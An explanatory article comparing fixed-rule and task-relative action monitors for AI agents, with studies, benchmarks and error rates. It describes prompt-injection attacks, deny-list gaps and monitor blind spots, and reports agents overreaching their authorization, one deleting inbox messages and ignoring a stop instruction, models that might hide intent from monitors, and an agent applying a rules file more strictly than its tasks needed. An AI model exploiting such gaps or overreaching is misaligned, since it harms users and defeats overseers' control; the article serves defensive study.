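# Should monitors of AI agents judge actions against the stated task or against fixed rules?

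## What an action monitor decides

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task, which a user describes in ordinary words, by calling tools. Tools are functions that read an email, run a command, delete a file or make a payment. An action monitor is a separate program or model that checks a call before it runs and allows or blocks it. Such monitors are now common. In Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, a second model reviews actions by default in interactive sessions, according to the product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*.

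A monitor can compare an agent's action with the task the user stated or with a set of rules that apply whatever the task is. The choice affects which mistakes the monitor makes and who can get past it.

### Between proposal and execution

An agent works in a loop. At each turn, a control program called the harness gives the model the task, the tool calls so far and what they returned as its current context. The model then either proposes another tool call or ends the task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on enforcing policies on agents, describes the loop this way. A tool call consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipient and amount of a payment. For a monitor, an action is a single tool call that the agent has proposed but that has not yet run.

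An agent's tool call has no effect until other software executes it, so a monitor can check the call first. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard with one message for listing tools and another for calling one. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a proxy that sits between the agent and the tool server, reads each call, and forwards it, blocks it or asks the user to decide. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, examined coding agents that work in much the same way. An approved call goes to the tool. If a call is blocked, the agent receives a notice and can then try something else or report to the user.

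Many calls never reach the monitor. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the machine where it can freely read files and edit a designated folder. The monitor reviews only calls that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside the company. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the monitor, which denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

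### One transfer, two verdicts

Suppose an agent has a tool called send_money. One user asks it to refund the person who sent her money last week, and it proposes a transfer to that person. Another user asks it to summarize his inbox, and it proposes a transfer while reading his mail. The second transfer is theft because the task didn't call for it, even though both calls may have the same recipient and amount. Tiffany and colleagues give this example and conclude that no rule written in advance can handle both cases, because a rule that permits transfers exposes the second user to theft and a rule that forbids them blocks the first user's refund.

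A monitor can check two things about that transfer: whether it serves the task the user stated, and whether it is forbidden whatever the task. The first check is task-relative, because its verdict depends on the user's request, while the second applies a fixed rule.

An action can pass one test and fail the other. A rule that allows small payments would permit an unrelated small transfer in the middle of an inbox summary. A rule that forbids all payments would block the refund, even though it serves the task. Conflicts of this second kind are common in software work. For example, Claude Code's monitor by default blocks force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared code repository. Developers sometimes want to force push, so Anthropic lets the user clear the block by naming both the action and the branch it would overwrite.

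*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) reports a small test that shows both failures. With no policy, an agent completed an average of 14 out of 20 file and email tasks. Under a fixed policy that blocked every action that changes anything, it completed none. Under a looser policy that blocked only deletion, it completed 12.2, but that policy did nothing to stop the agent from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward sensitive messages. An unrestricted agent obeyed that email even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. Because all 20 tasks required writing something, the stricter policy was certain to block them all, so the test illustrates the dilemma more than it measures it.

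The right permissions can also change between two requests from the same person. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tells a browser agent to comment on an issue in a project tracker and then to summarize it. Only the first task needs write access to the comment box. An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions at installation, but an agent's purpose isn't set until someone types a request.

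*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that the action alone reveals very little. One of the researchers went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks that expose agents to planted instructions, and found for each a routine setting in which a real user might want the same thing. For example, a user might send $30,000 in instalments of under $10,000 to make a down payment under a daily transfer limit, or make an outsider the owner of a project because a co-founder has joined. This shows that innocent versions exist, but not how common they are. Forwarding a login code to an outside address can also be innocent, if the recipient is a trusted partner, but a fixed rule against it would probably inconvenience honest users very little.

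### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor can allow an action it should block, or block one it should allow. The miss rate measures the first error and the false-block rate the second:

miss rate = unauthorized actions the monitor allowed ÷ all unauthorized actions it judged

false-block rate = authorized actions the monitor blocked ÷ all authorized actions it judged

These definitions are from Yang and colleagues, but others use different names for the same quantities. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the terms "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate", and OpenAI reports recall, which is one minus the miss rate.

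Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them unauthorized. The monitor misses two of the ten, a miss rate of 20%, and blocks 20 of the other 990, a false-block rate of about 2%. Of its 28 blocks, 20 are wrong. Unauthorized actions are rare in ordinary use, so most of a monitor's blocks can be wrong even when its false-block rate is low.

Neither the miss rate nor the false-block rate means much alone, since a monitor that blocks everything misses nothing. Yang and colleagues accidentally came close to this when they put a stronger model into Claude Code's monitor. Misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but the new model had refused every one of the 197 requests for a closer second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

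Both rates also depend on the definition of an authorized action. Yang and colleagues took their definition from benchmark answers that specify which objects an agent may change in each task. Harder cases turn up outside benchmarks. If a user names the wrong file and asks for its deletion, Tiffany and colleagues treat the deletion as within the task, so there is no reason for their monitor to stop it. An evaluator who scored the monitor by what the user really wanted would count the allowed deletion as a miss.

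### Where bad actions come from

Anthropic's engineering post gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The first is overreach, which the post calls overeager behavior, where the agent understands the user's goal and tries to achieve it but goes further than the user authorized. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what it is acting on, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. The third is prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, that redirect it from the user's task. The fourth is a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

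A fifth source is a dishonest user who deliberately asks for the harm. Siu and colleagues separate this case from planted instructions because the remedies differ. Checking who issued a command exposes a web page posing as the user, but doesn't stop a real user with a bad purpose.

Overreach is a significant item on this list. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that, in 6,864 runs across 24 agent configurations, agents exceeded their authorization in 23.5% of cases under benign pressures and 17.6% under malicious injections. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 7.5% of the reports concerned actions outside the scope of the task and 4.2% concerned consequential steps that the agent took without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox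 anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

For a task-relative check, the important difference among the five is whether the stated task remains a sound yardstick.

| Source of the bad action | Who wrote the stated task | What the monitor can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach | An honest user | The task |
| Honest mistake | An honest user | The task |
| Prompt injection | An honest user | The task, if the monitor takes it only from the user's own words |
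| Model with aims of its own | An honest user | The task, though not the agent's account of how an action serves it |
| Dishonest user | The attacker | Neither the task nor the reasons offered for it |

The condition on prompt injection matters because planted text enters through what the agent reads and leaves the user's request unchanged, so a transfer in the middle of an inbox summary still looks out of place. That protection weakens if the monitor also reads the planted text, because the attacker then supplies part of the context, meaning everything the monitor reads besides the action itself. If the model has aims of its own, the request is still genuine, but the agent can choose actions that look like part of the job. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their monitor offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model may submit a harmless-looking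 request or act inside the sandbox, which the monitor does not cover.

If the user is dishonest, the stated task is the wrong standard for judging actions. Suppose a thief takes over someone's session and asks for a "refund" to his own account. The transfer serves the stated task. Siu and colleagues distinguish between testing whether the objective is authorized and testing whether the action serves it. An action that serves an unauthorized objective still passes the second test. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge this limit, since their system assumes that the request really comes from the user and does not judge whether it is benign. A fixed rule against payments to new recipients would stop the thief whatever he typed, but it would also stop some honest refunds.

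### Why false blocks are a security problem

One wrongly blocked refund is a nuisance, but many such blocks weaken the protection itself. Systems that stop an action commonly ask a person to approve it, and people who see too many of these prompts stop reading them, which is usually called approval fatigue. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Giri and Raina (2026) similarly report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that Amazon's coding agent Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls over a sample week, and users agreed 97.1% of the time.

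Most of the commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. It is more telling that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though people also reject plans simply because they are poor. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers consider an underestimate. In an experiment by Anthropic, most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which also suggests inattention.

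Other users remove the prompts altogether. Trębacz and colleagues describe some who switch to an unrestricted mode and others who write allow rules so broad that almost any command passes. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and in Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool trusted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval of everything, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little, such as a one-line command to run a script whose contents the prompt did not show. False blocks lead to misses when they drive users to switch the monitor off.

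Many people who review an agent's requests already judge them against the task, or believe they do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of practitioners said they are less likely to grant a request that does not fit the task. Participants in Yan's experiment were more lenient. People without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of them outside the assigned tasks. In the group that had set standing rules beforehand, 148 out-of-task actions went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

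## Fixed rules and what they can guarantee

Approval fatigue does not affect a rule enforced by software. The thousandth transfer gets the same check as the first, and nothing a user, an agent or an attacker writes in the conversation can change the result. But the rule cannot distinguish a refund from a theft when the two calls are identical. The rule's value depends on whether someone can describe the forbidden actions without knowing the task, and whether the software recognizes those actions when an agent proposes them.

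### From call to verdict

A fixed-rule monitor intercepts a call before it runs and compares it with a set of allow and deny rules. If no rule matches, the monitor applies a default. It then passes the call to the tool or refuses it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a monitor. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway between agents and their tools that checks each request against the customer's rules before the tool receives it.

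Customers write those rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. A rule for the refund example might look like this, in slightly simplified form:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
when { ["ana@example.com", "raj@example.com"].contains(context.input.recipient)
       && context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

The rule allows transfers of up to $100 to two past customers, Ana and Raj. It is the only rule that allows transfers, so the gateway blocks any other transfer.

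| Proposed transfer | User's request | Verdict | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to Ana | Refund Ana | Allow | Yes |
| $60 to Ana | Summarize the inbox | Allow | No |
| $60 to a new customer | Refund the new customer | Refuse | No |
| $60 to a thief's account | "Refund" the thief, typed in a stolen session | Refuse | Yes |

The two errors occur because the gateway has no access to the request. A rule can check who the user is and which tool the agent called, but under AWS's *policy schema constraints* the only other context available to it is the call's arguments. The same restriction stops the thief, because nothing he writes to describe his transfer can add his account to the list.

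Rules can conflict. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language, gives an example in which one rule allows a user to create task lists but another forbids it because the user is an intern. In such cases, Cedar follows the prohibition. It also refuses any request that no rule permits. Evaluation always finishes, and the same request, rules and data always produce the same decision.

Refusing by default has been a principle of computer security since the 1960s, and is called fail-safe defaults. The reasoning is that people notice a missing entry sooner in an allow list than in a deny list. An honest user who is wrongly refused complains, but when an action is missing from a deny list, it goes through and perhaps nobody notices.

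Coding agents usually follow a looser scheme, which Chen and Lin (2026) describe in *One Goal, Many Commands* as three lists. Commands on the deny list never run, commands on the allow list run immediately, and all others go to the user or, in some newer products, to a model for approval. For those other commands, the scheme is only as reliable as the user's or model's judgment.

Some rule languages can do more than allow or refuse an action. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check and a response to enforce. A refund rule could run before every transfer and, if the recipient is new, stop the agent, take some other prescribed action or ask the user to inspect the call. It could also prompt the agent's model to re-examine what it is doing, but then the outcome again depends on a model's judgment.

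A sandbox applies fixed rules at a lower level, restricting which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever command the agent used to start it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) distinguishes sandboxing from checking each call, because a sandbox limits the damage an agent can do without deciding whether a particular action is authorized. For instance, a sandbox that lets the agent contact a payment service won't distinguish one payment from another.

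### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Security researchers call a component that checks every access a reference monitor, and usually credit the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. Such a monitor must see every access, must be protected from tampering by the program it watches, and should be small enough for people to verify. Real products sometimes fall short of these requirements. Rashidi's *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) lists two since-patched flaws in Claude Code that let a hostile project run code or leak access keys before the user had confirmed trusting the project. A correct rule would not have prevented the harm, which came before the check.

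Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only some policies. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which. He treats a run of a program as a sequence of steps. The monitor sees the steps so far and can stop the next one, but it cannot see the future or compare the run with other runs that might have happened. Any policy it enforces must therefore judge each run by itself. Every violation must show after a finite number of steps, and once it shows, nothing that happens later can repair it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property. If Γ is the set of acceptable runs and σ is a run, then Γ is a safety property when

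σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is a step i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. In words, every bad run has a point after which no continuation could make it acceptable.

"Never pay anyone outside the list" is a safety property because a violation is detectable as soon as it happens. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not, because a refund could still come no matter how long the customer has waited. A monitor can block payments to people outside the list, but it can't make the agent issue refunds. It also can't exactly enforce a ban on leaking information from one variable to another, because whether information flows depends on what would have happened in other runs. Monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

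Every policy this kind of monitor can enforce is a safety property, but Schneider shows that there are some safety properties it cannot enforce. For example, it cannot enforce "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer", because halting the program does not stop time from passing. Later researchers showed that monitors that can insert or suppress actions, instead of only halting the program, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

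None of this favors fixed rules over task-relative checks. A policy against payments that the user's request does not call for is also a safety property if the request counts as part of the run, because such a payment breaks the policy as soon as it happens. The two approaches differ in the test the monitor must carry out at each step. Code can compare a recipient with a list, but deciding whether a payment serves a request written in ordinary English takes interpretation.

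A fixed rule can still depend on what happened earlier in a run. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages once it has read a file, so the monitor needs to track only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a more selective version for agents, called FORGE, which records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and sensitive data may have influenced it.

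Suppose a user asks for a summary of a supplier's document, and the document contains planted instructions to send out internal data. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, then tries to send an email. FORGE blocks the email without anyone needing to recognize the attack. It would also block the same email if the user had knowingly asked the agent to answer the supplier using the confidential file. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes the monitor intercepts every action, its record of influences is accurate, and the policy matches its author's intent.

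### Recognizing every form of an action

Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages holds only if whoever wrote it has identified every way to send one, including ways "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. That is easy for a tool called send_money with a recipient field, but much harder for a command shell, where many programs can do the same thing.

Chen and Lin measured how often deny lists block one form of an operation but miss others. They collected 1,709 lists, containing 13,332 rules, from coding-agent projects on GitHub. For each list, they identified the file operations it blocked in at least one form, such as reading or deleting a certain kind of file. They then had a language model propose other commands with the same effect and ran those commands in a sandbox to see whether they worked. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete.

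The gaps arose because the people who wrote the lists overlooked obscure commands and deliberately left out versatile ones that developers need for ordinary work. Closing the gaps would take an average of 217 more commands per list. Many of these have harmless uses, so a complete list would also block a good deal of legitimate work. Professional maintenance doesn't guarantee a complete list. Claude Code has a built-in list of commands that must go to its reviewing model even if the user's own rules allow them. Chen and Lin found an omission in that list and reported it to Anthropic.

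The study covers only file operations and assumes an attacker who already controls what the agent proposes. This assumption fits prompt injection better than overreach, since a merely overeager agent will probably try a common command first. But an agent often tries another route after a refusal, and its next command may be one the rule author forgot to cover.

A better approach is to put the rule at a point that every form of the action must pass through. A sandbox that makes a folder unreadable works no matter which program tries to read it. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a similar design for browser agents. It checks the requests a browser sends to a website and ignores the agent's clicks and keystrokes, since any change to the site has to arrive as a request. Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about clicks are brittle, while rules at too high a level may not correspond to anything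 concrete.

### How rules loosen in use

A good set of rules may weaken as users add exceptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a general-purpose interpreter, which is nearly as permissive because it runs whatever code the agent gives it. Anthropic does not state whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about half or nearly all of the rule-writers had in effect switched off the check on shell commands. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

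People probably write such rules for the same reason they leave versatile commands off deny lists. An interpreter is one entry on a list but can do almost anything, so a developer who allows it to avoid prompts about harmless scripts also permits harmful ones. Anthropic addressed this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews the agent's actions. Claude Code suspends any allow rule that would let arbitrary code skip the review, and restores it when the user leaves auto mode.

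Rules can also be wrong from the start. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* teaches the language with a rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless and errs on the safe side, but it appears in the vendor's own teaching example. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on securing coding agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and none addressed errors in writing the policy.

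### Enforced rules and written instructions

Many developers write a rule into the agent's instructions, such as "only refund customers on this list", and rely on the model to comply instead of building a gate. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls these "Pretty Please" rules and advises against relying on them wherever code could enforce the same policy. The paper accepts that some policies, such as a rule against flattering the user, are too vague to enforce in code, so developers have to use a method that works only some of the time.

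Written rules can reduce violations. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in over 98% of threat episodes when it had not seen the policy. With the policy in its prompt, it did so in 13% to 15% of them, but it also refused about 9% of harmless tasks. Having a separate model check each call against the policy did not clearly help, since three such guards let through 10% to 17% of attacks. A guard trained for the purpose let through about 8%. Separating the monitor from the agent therefore does not guarantee compliance if the monitor is itself a model reading a policy.

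Agents comply less often when they lack the facts needed to apply a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), putting general rules in the prompt reduced violations from 95.3% to 40.7% of risky cases, but the agents could not see the details those rules depended on. Rules enforced in code would have the same problem unless the code had access to the missing records.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison. In a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, people tried to talk a simulated bank's payment agent into breaking its policy. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without a coded check on each transfer, leaving the prompts unchanged. At the levels where the policy allowed only some recipients, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

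The zero mainly confirms that the software worked, because the check refuses any recipient who is not on the list and the benchmark counts payments to those same recipients. The models' own record is more informative. They failed in only 0.18% of runs, five of the 14 never failed, and a single contestant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 failures. Uchibeke's company makes the check. The benchmark contains no honest requests, so it can't measure how often the check would wrongly block one.

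One group of attacks in the contest illustrates the guarantee. Some contestants forged a message that made it look as if the bank had already verified the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed their full conversations, seven models made a total of 111 forbidden payments without the check and none with it, because the code looked up the actual recipient and ignored the conversation. The check still allowed payments in 25,370 of the attack runs. These all went to approved recipients, but the check couldn't determine whether they were entitled to the money.

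Uchibeke's earlier paper reports a larger difference. Attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time without strict enforcement and in none of 879 attempts with it. But the first group faced a permissive policy and the second a restrictive one, so the difference does not isolate the effect of enforcement.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether gates also help an agent do its job. In their simulated airline, the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. The agent had the policy in its instructions. Adding four coded checks raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0% for GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. For the stronger GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test without a repeat. The gates helped because a forbidden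 change, such as canceling a non-refundable booking, makes the task fail, while a refusal from a gate gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

Nearly all of the gain for GPT-4o mini came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked a call. Another of the four gates was right in only 5% of its blocks, although both gates were deterministic and encoded policies that sounded sensible.

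The evidence for coding agents is more limited. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a one-page rules file with a gate that blocked requests to forbidden parts of a test service. Agents behind the gate attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 steps, three times without the file and twice with it, and the gate blocked all five. A script error left the gate on in every run, so the study can't show whether the file alone would have restrained the agents.

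It did find that the file hurt one agent's performance. OpenAI's Codex applied a line in the file more strictly than the tasks required, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Three other agents read the same line, and their scores barely changed. Dhuri's gate avoided this problem of interpretation, but it worked only because he had listed the forbidden requests in advance.

### The argument for deterministic limits

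In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, written when Anthropic released auto mode, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued for fixed limits. He was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections.

Christodorescu and colleagues develop the same argument. Even if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized actions, attackers can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. An attacker with no skill but 100 independent tries against a 1% miss rate would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Products can limit the number of tries. Claude Code, for instance, goes back to asking the user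 after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

A deterministic monitor is consistent but not necessarily correct. A deny list with a gap fails every time someone uses the gap. Chen and Lin point out that projects often store these lists alongside their code, where an attacker may be able to read them. Willison's argument is therefore much stronger for sandboxes than for command lists. Both are deterministic, but a sandbox doesn't have to recognize each command.

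The more fundamental reply is that a general-purpose agent has no purpose until the user types a request. Christodorescu and colleagues, who themselves favor deterministic enforcement, illustrated this with the project tracker. The agent also generates its program as it runs, so no one can analyze the code beforehand to see which permissions it needs. A rule written in advance has to cover every task the user might set, which makes it too loose for most of them or too strict for some.

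The reply is weaker for an agent with one job. An airline's booking agent or a shop's refund agent has a fixed purpose, its tools have clearly named arguments, and the business already has a written policy on who gets how much. Fixed rules can cover much of what matters there, if someone checks how often each rule is right. At the other extreme, for a coding agent with a shell, fixed rules can set the outer limits, such as which folders and network addresses it can reach, and forbid the few actions that almost no task requires.

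## Asking a model whether an action serves the task

Most of a coding agent's work falls within the outer limits that fixed rules can set, and whether an action there should be allowed often depends on what the user asked for. A monitor can take the request into account if it is a language model. The developer gives this model instructions, the user's request and the proposed action, and it outputs "allow" or "block". It can allow a payment when the user asked for a customer refund and block the same payment when the user asked for an inbox summary, without anyone listing the permitted recipients in advance.

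However, the verdict depends on how a model interprets ordinary language, and anything else the model reads can influence the verdict. Published systems differ in the test they ask the model to apply and in how much they let it read.

### Testing for relevance

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed an early monitor of this kind as a defense against prompt injection. Task Shield checks whether an instruction serves the user's task, whereas existing defenses mostly checked whether it was harmful. A planted instruction to post a summary on social media may look harmless, but it doesn't serve the task of a user who only wanted the summary.

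Task Shield works in three steps. First, a language model extracts every instruction from each new message, including implied ones. Instructions from the user go on a list of tasks. The model then takes each instruction from any other source, such as the agent's plans, its tool calls and the text its tools return, and scores how much it contributes to each task on the list, from 0 to 1. Task Shield adds up the scores:

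C(e) = Σ c(e, t), summed over all the user's tasks t

Here e is the instruction under test and c(e, t) is its contribution to task t. If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. In the third step, it stops the call if the instruction was a tool call, and it reminds the agent what the user asked for.

The scores are graded because agents often approach a goal indirectly. A call that checks whether a meeting room is free scores high because the booking depends on the result. Searching recent files for a budget the user wants to share gets a middling score because it is a reasonable guess. Emailing Bob when the user asked for an email to Alice contributes nothing.

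Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, which became the standard benchmark for such defenses. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office suite, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, code checks the simulated accounts and files to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues used code instead of a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a model judging it. A later version, described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*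 (2026), has more than 900 cases.

The strongest of three attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in 300 cases (47.69%) with no defense and 13 (2.07%) with Task Shield. Under attack, the agent also completed more of the users' tasks with Task Shield, 69.79% compared with 50.08% without it. When there was no attack, it completed 71 of the 97 tasks with Task Shield and 67 without, so the monitor didn't noticeably interfere with legitimate work. Another defense, designed to detect injections, let 7.95% of attacks succeed and reduced task completion to 41.24% when there was no attack.

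These results are now mainly of historical interest. Jia and colleagues ran each case once, on models from a single family, and they acknowledge that an attack aimed at the scoring model might do better. The attack success rate also doesn't measure how often a monitor misses bad actions, because GPT-4o failed to carry out about half of the attacks even with no defense. In many of those cases, a monitor would have had no bad action to judge.

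AgentDojo also favors relevance tests because some of its attacker goals are clearly unrelated to the user's task. In one case, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker's goal is to send a security code to a stranger. A monitor that interprets the request correctly can easily classify sending the code as irrelevant. Nine of Task Shield's 13 failures were in the banking tasks, probably because some of the users' own requests there are for payments, which makes an attacker's payment look more relevant.

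The test is harder when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. Jia and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "Complete my to-do list tasks." The agent learns the actual tasks, such as paying the electricity bill, only by reading the list. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine well-known defenses on a new benchmark of 60 tasks, all of which include helpful instructions from third parties. Some of the defenses had stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo with almost no downside. On the new tasks, several failed to stop attacks and most of the others blocked far too much.

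In April 2025, Meta published a related monitor called AlignmentCheck, one of the three scanners in *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025). It reads the agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has obeyed planted instructions or drifted from the user's goal. According to *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (2026), a small classifier first screens incoming text for attacks, AlignmentCheck then decides whether the agent may use a tool, and a third scanner looks for insecure code.

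*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary of the research, reports that LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%. That figure covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much AlignmentCheck contributed. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck by itself detected 83% of attacks, with a false-block rate of 2.5%. Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production, though Chennabasappa and colleagues called AlignmentCheck "still experimental".

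Both monitors read material that an attacker can influence. Task Shield reads tool outputs, including any planted text. AlignmentCheck reads the reasoning of an agent that may already have been misled by that text.

### Shielding the monitor from the web

Google designed the monitor in its Chrome browser to avoid this problem. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) introduced it in December 2025 as the User Alignment Critic. Chrome's agent has a planning model that reads web pages and proposes the next action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. The critic is a separate model, built with Google's Gemini, that judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the raw web content. If it vetoes the action, it sends the planner the reason, and the planner proposes another action or, after repeated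 failures, can hand control back to the user.

Parker claims only that this design stops a web page from poisoning the critic directly. A page can still influence the planner, which chooses the actions the critic reviews. Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt and a planted review steers the agent to one seller's overpriced shirt. Adding a shirt to the cart serves the stated goal, and the critic doesn't see the review. The critic would have similar trouble with the to-do list, because it couldn't check whether a bill was on the list or came from somewhere else.

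Besides being checked by the critic, Chrome's agent is supposed to stop for the user's approval before it makes a purchase or payment or sends a message. Parker gives no error rates, so the critic is hard to compare with other monitors. Google has kept the basic design. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) still described the critic as reading only an action's metadata.

### Two stages in Claude Code

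Anthropic has published much more about the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode, which it calls a classifier. Read-only actions and edits to files in the user's project mostly skip it. It reviews most of the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier decides in up to two stages. In the first, the model is asked whether to block the action, told to err on the side of blocking, and limited to a single token, "yes" or "no". If it answers "no", the action runs. If it answers "yes", the model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the computation from the first. Most actions pass the first stage, so Anthropic runs the step-by-step reasoning only on the rest.

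The instructions require the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, regardless of how it is written. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate the script's contents. It treats several commands joined together as one action. This gives it an advantage over the deny lists that Chen and Lin studied, which fail whenever someone writes a command in a form the list omits.

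In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders, many of them disguised. It collected the overreach cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| | False blocks, real calls | Misses, real overreach | Misses, synthetic data theft |
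|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks. In a session with 200 reviewed calls, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 17, and the full classifier would wrongly stop fewer than one on average. After a false block, the agent typically has to retry only once.

The second stage also increases misses. It receives only the actions the first stage has flagged, so any additional misses must be bad actions that the first stage caught and the second released. About three-fifths of the missed overreach and two-thirds of the missed data thefts were therefore actions the classifier had initially flagged. Reasoning for longer made the classifier more lenient, and that leniency was usually correct.

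Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", but it is the least certain of the three. It represents about nine cases out of 52, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

The miss rate also depends heavily on the requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous instructions, and the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged. They caution that this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side on purpose.

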